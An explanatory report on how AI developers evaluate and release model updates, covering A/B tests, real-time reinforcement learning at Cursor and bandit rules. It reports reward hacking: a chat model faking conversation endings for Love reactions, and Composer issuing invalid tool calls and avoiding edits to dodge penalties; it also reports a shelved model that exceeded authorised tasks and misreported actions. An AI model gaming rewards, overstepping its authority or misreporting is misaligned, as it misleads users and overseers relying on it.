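Both versions earned more Love reactions, but the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly or ended conversations for no reason. People often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model had learned to imitate endings. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose.

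The moderate version's gain is also less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because that value was calculated as if every prompt were independent. If repeated prompts from the same users increased the variance by just 17%, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The aggressive version's gain is much larger than chance could easily explain.

If the developer scores each version by a weighted sum of the two measures, the best choice depends on the weights. Suppose the developer would give up k percentage points of Love reactions to avoid losing one percentage point of helpfulness. The aggressive version is best if k is below about 1.5, the moderate version if k is between 1.5 and 2.4, and the baseline if k is higher. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version's balance. The calculation leaves out safety, which also got worse in both the moderate and aggressive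 versions.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases updates much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards for further training. Each new version must pass automated tests before release, and the whole process takes about five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

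Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid requests to software tools, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

Frequent releases make it easier to replace a faulty version, but they also create more chances for a fault. A company that released a new version every five hours would make about 1,750 releases a year. If each had a 0.1% chance of a serious fault that the automated tests missed, the company could expect nearly two releases a year with such a fault.

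Cursor reports that a new default model for Tab, its code-completion feature, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If usage stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions, which a count of accepted suggestions would not have shown.

Some release decisions depend mainly on safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and misreported its actions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

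### Do developers use bandit rules?

There is little public evidence that AI developers use formal bandit rules to decide on releases. The accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor describe A/B tests, automated evaluations, reward models and staff judgment, but no bandit algorithm for choosing which version to release. Companies publish few details about individual decisions, so they may use such methods without disclosing it.

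The closest match in the research is Deb and colleagues' rule for limiting losses relative to a trusted version, which they tested only in simulations. The rule also measures quality by users' preferences, so it would count a flattering answer as an improvement if users preferred it.

Developers also have practical reasons to prefer A/B tests. Feit and Berman found that a well-sized test followed by a single release had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling under a wide range of conditions. The test is simpler to run and gives the developer a clear point at which to review the evidence and stop a release.
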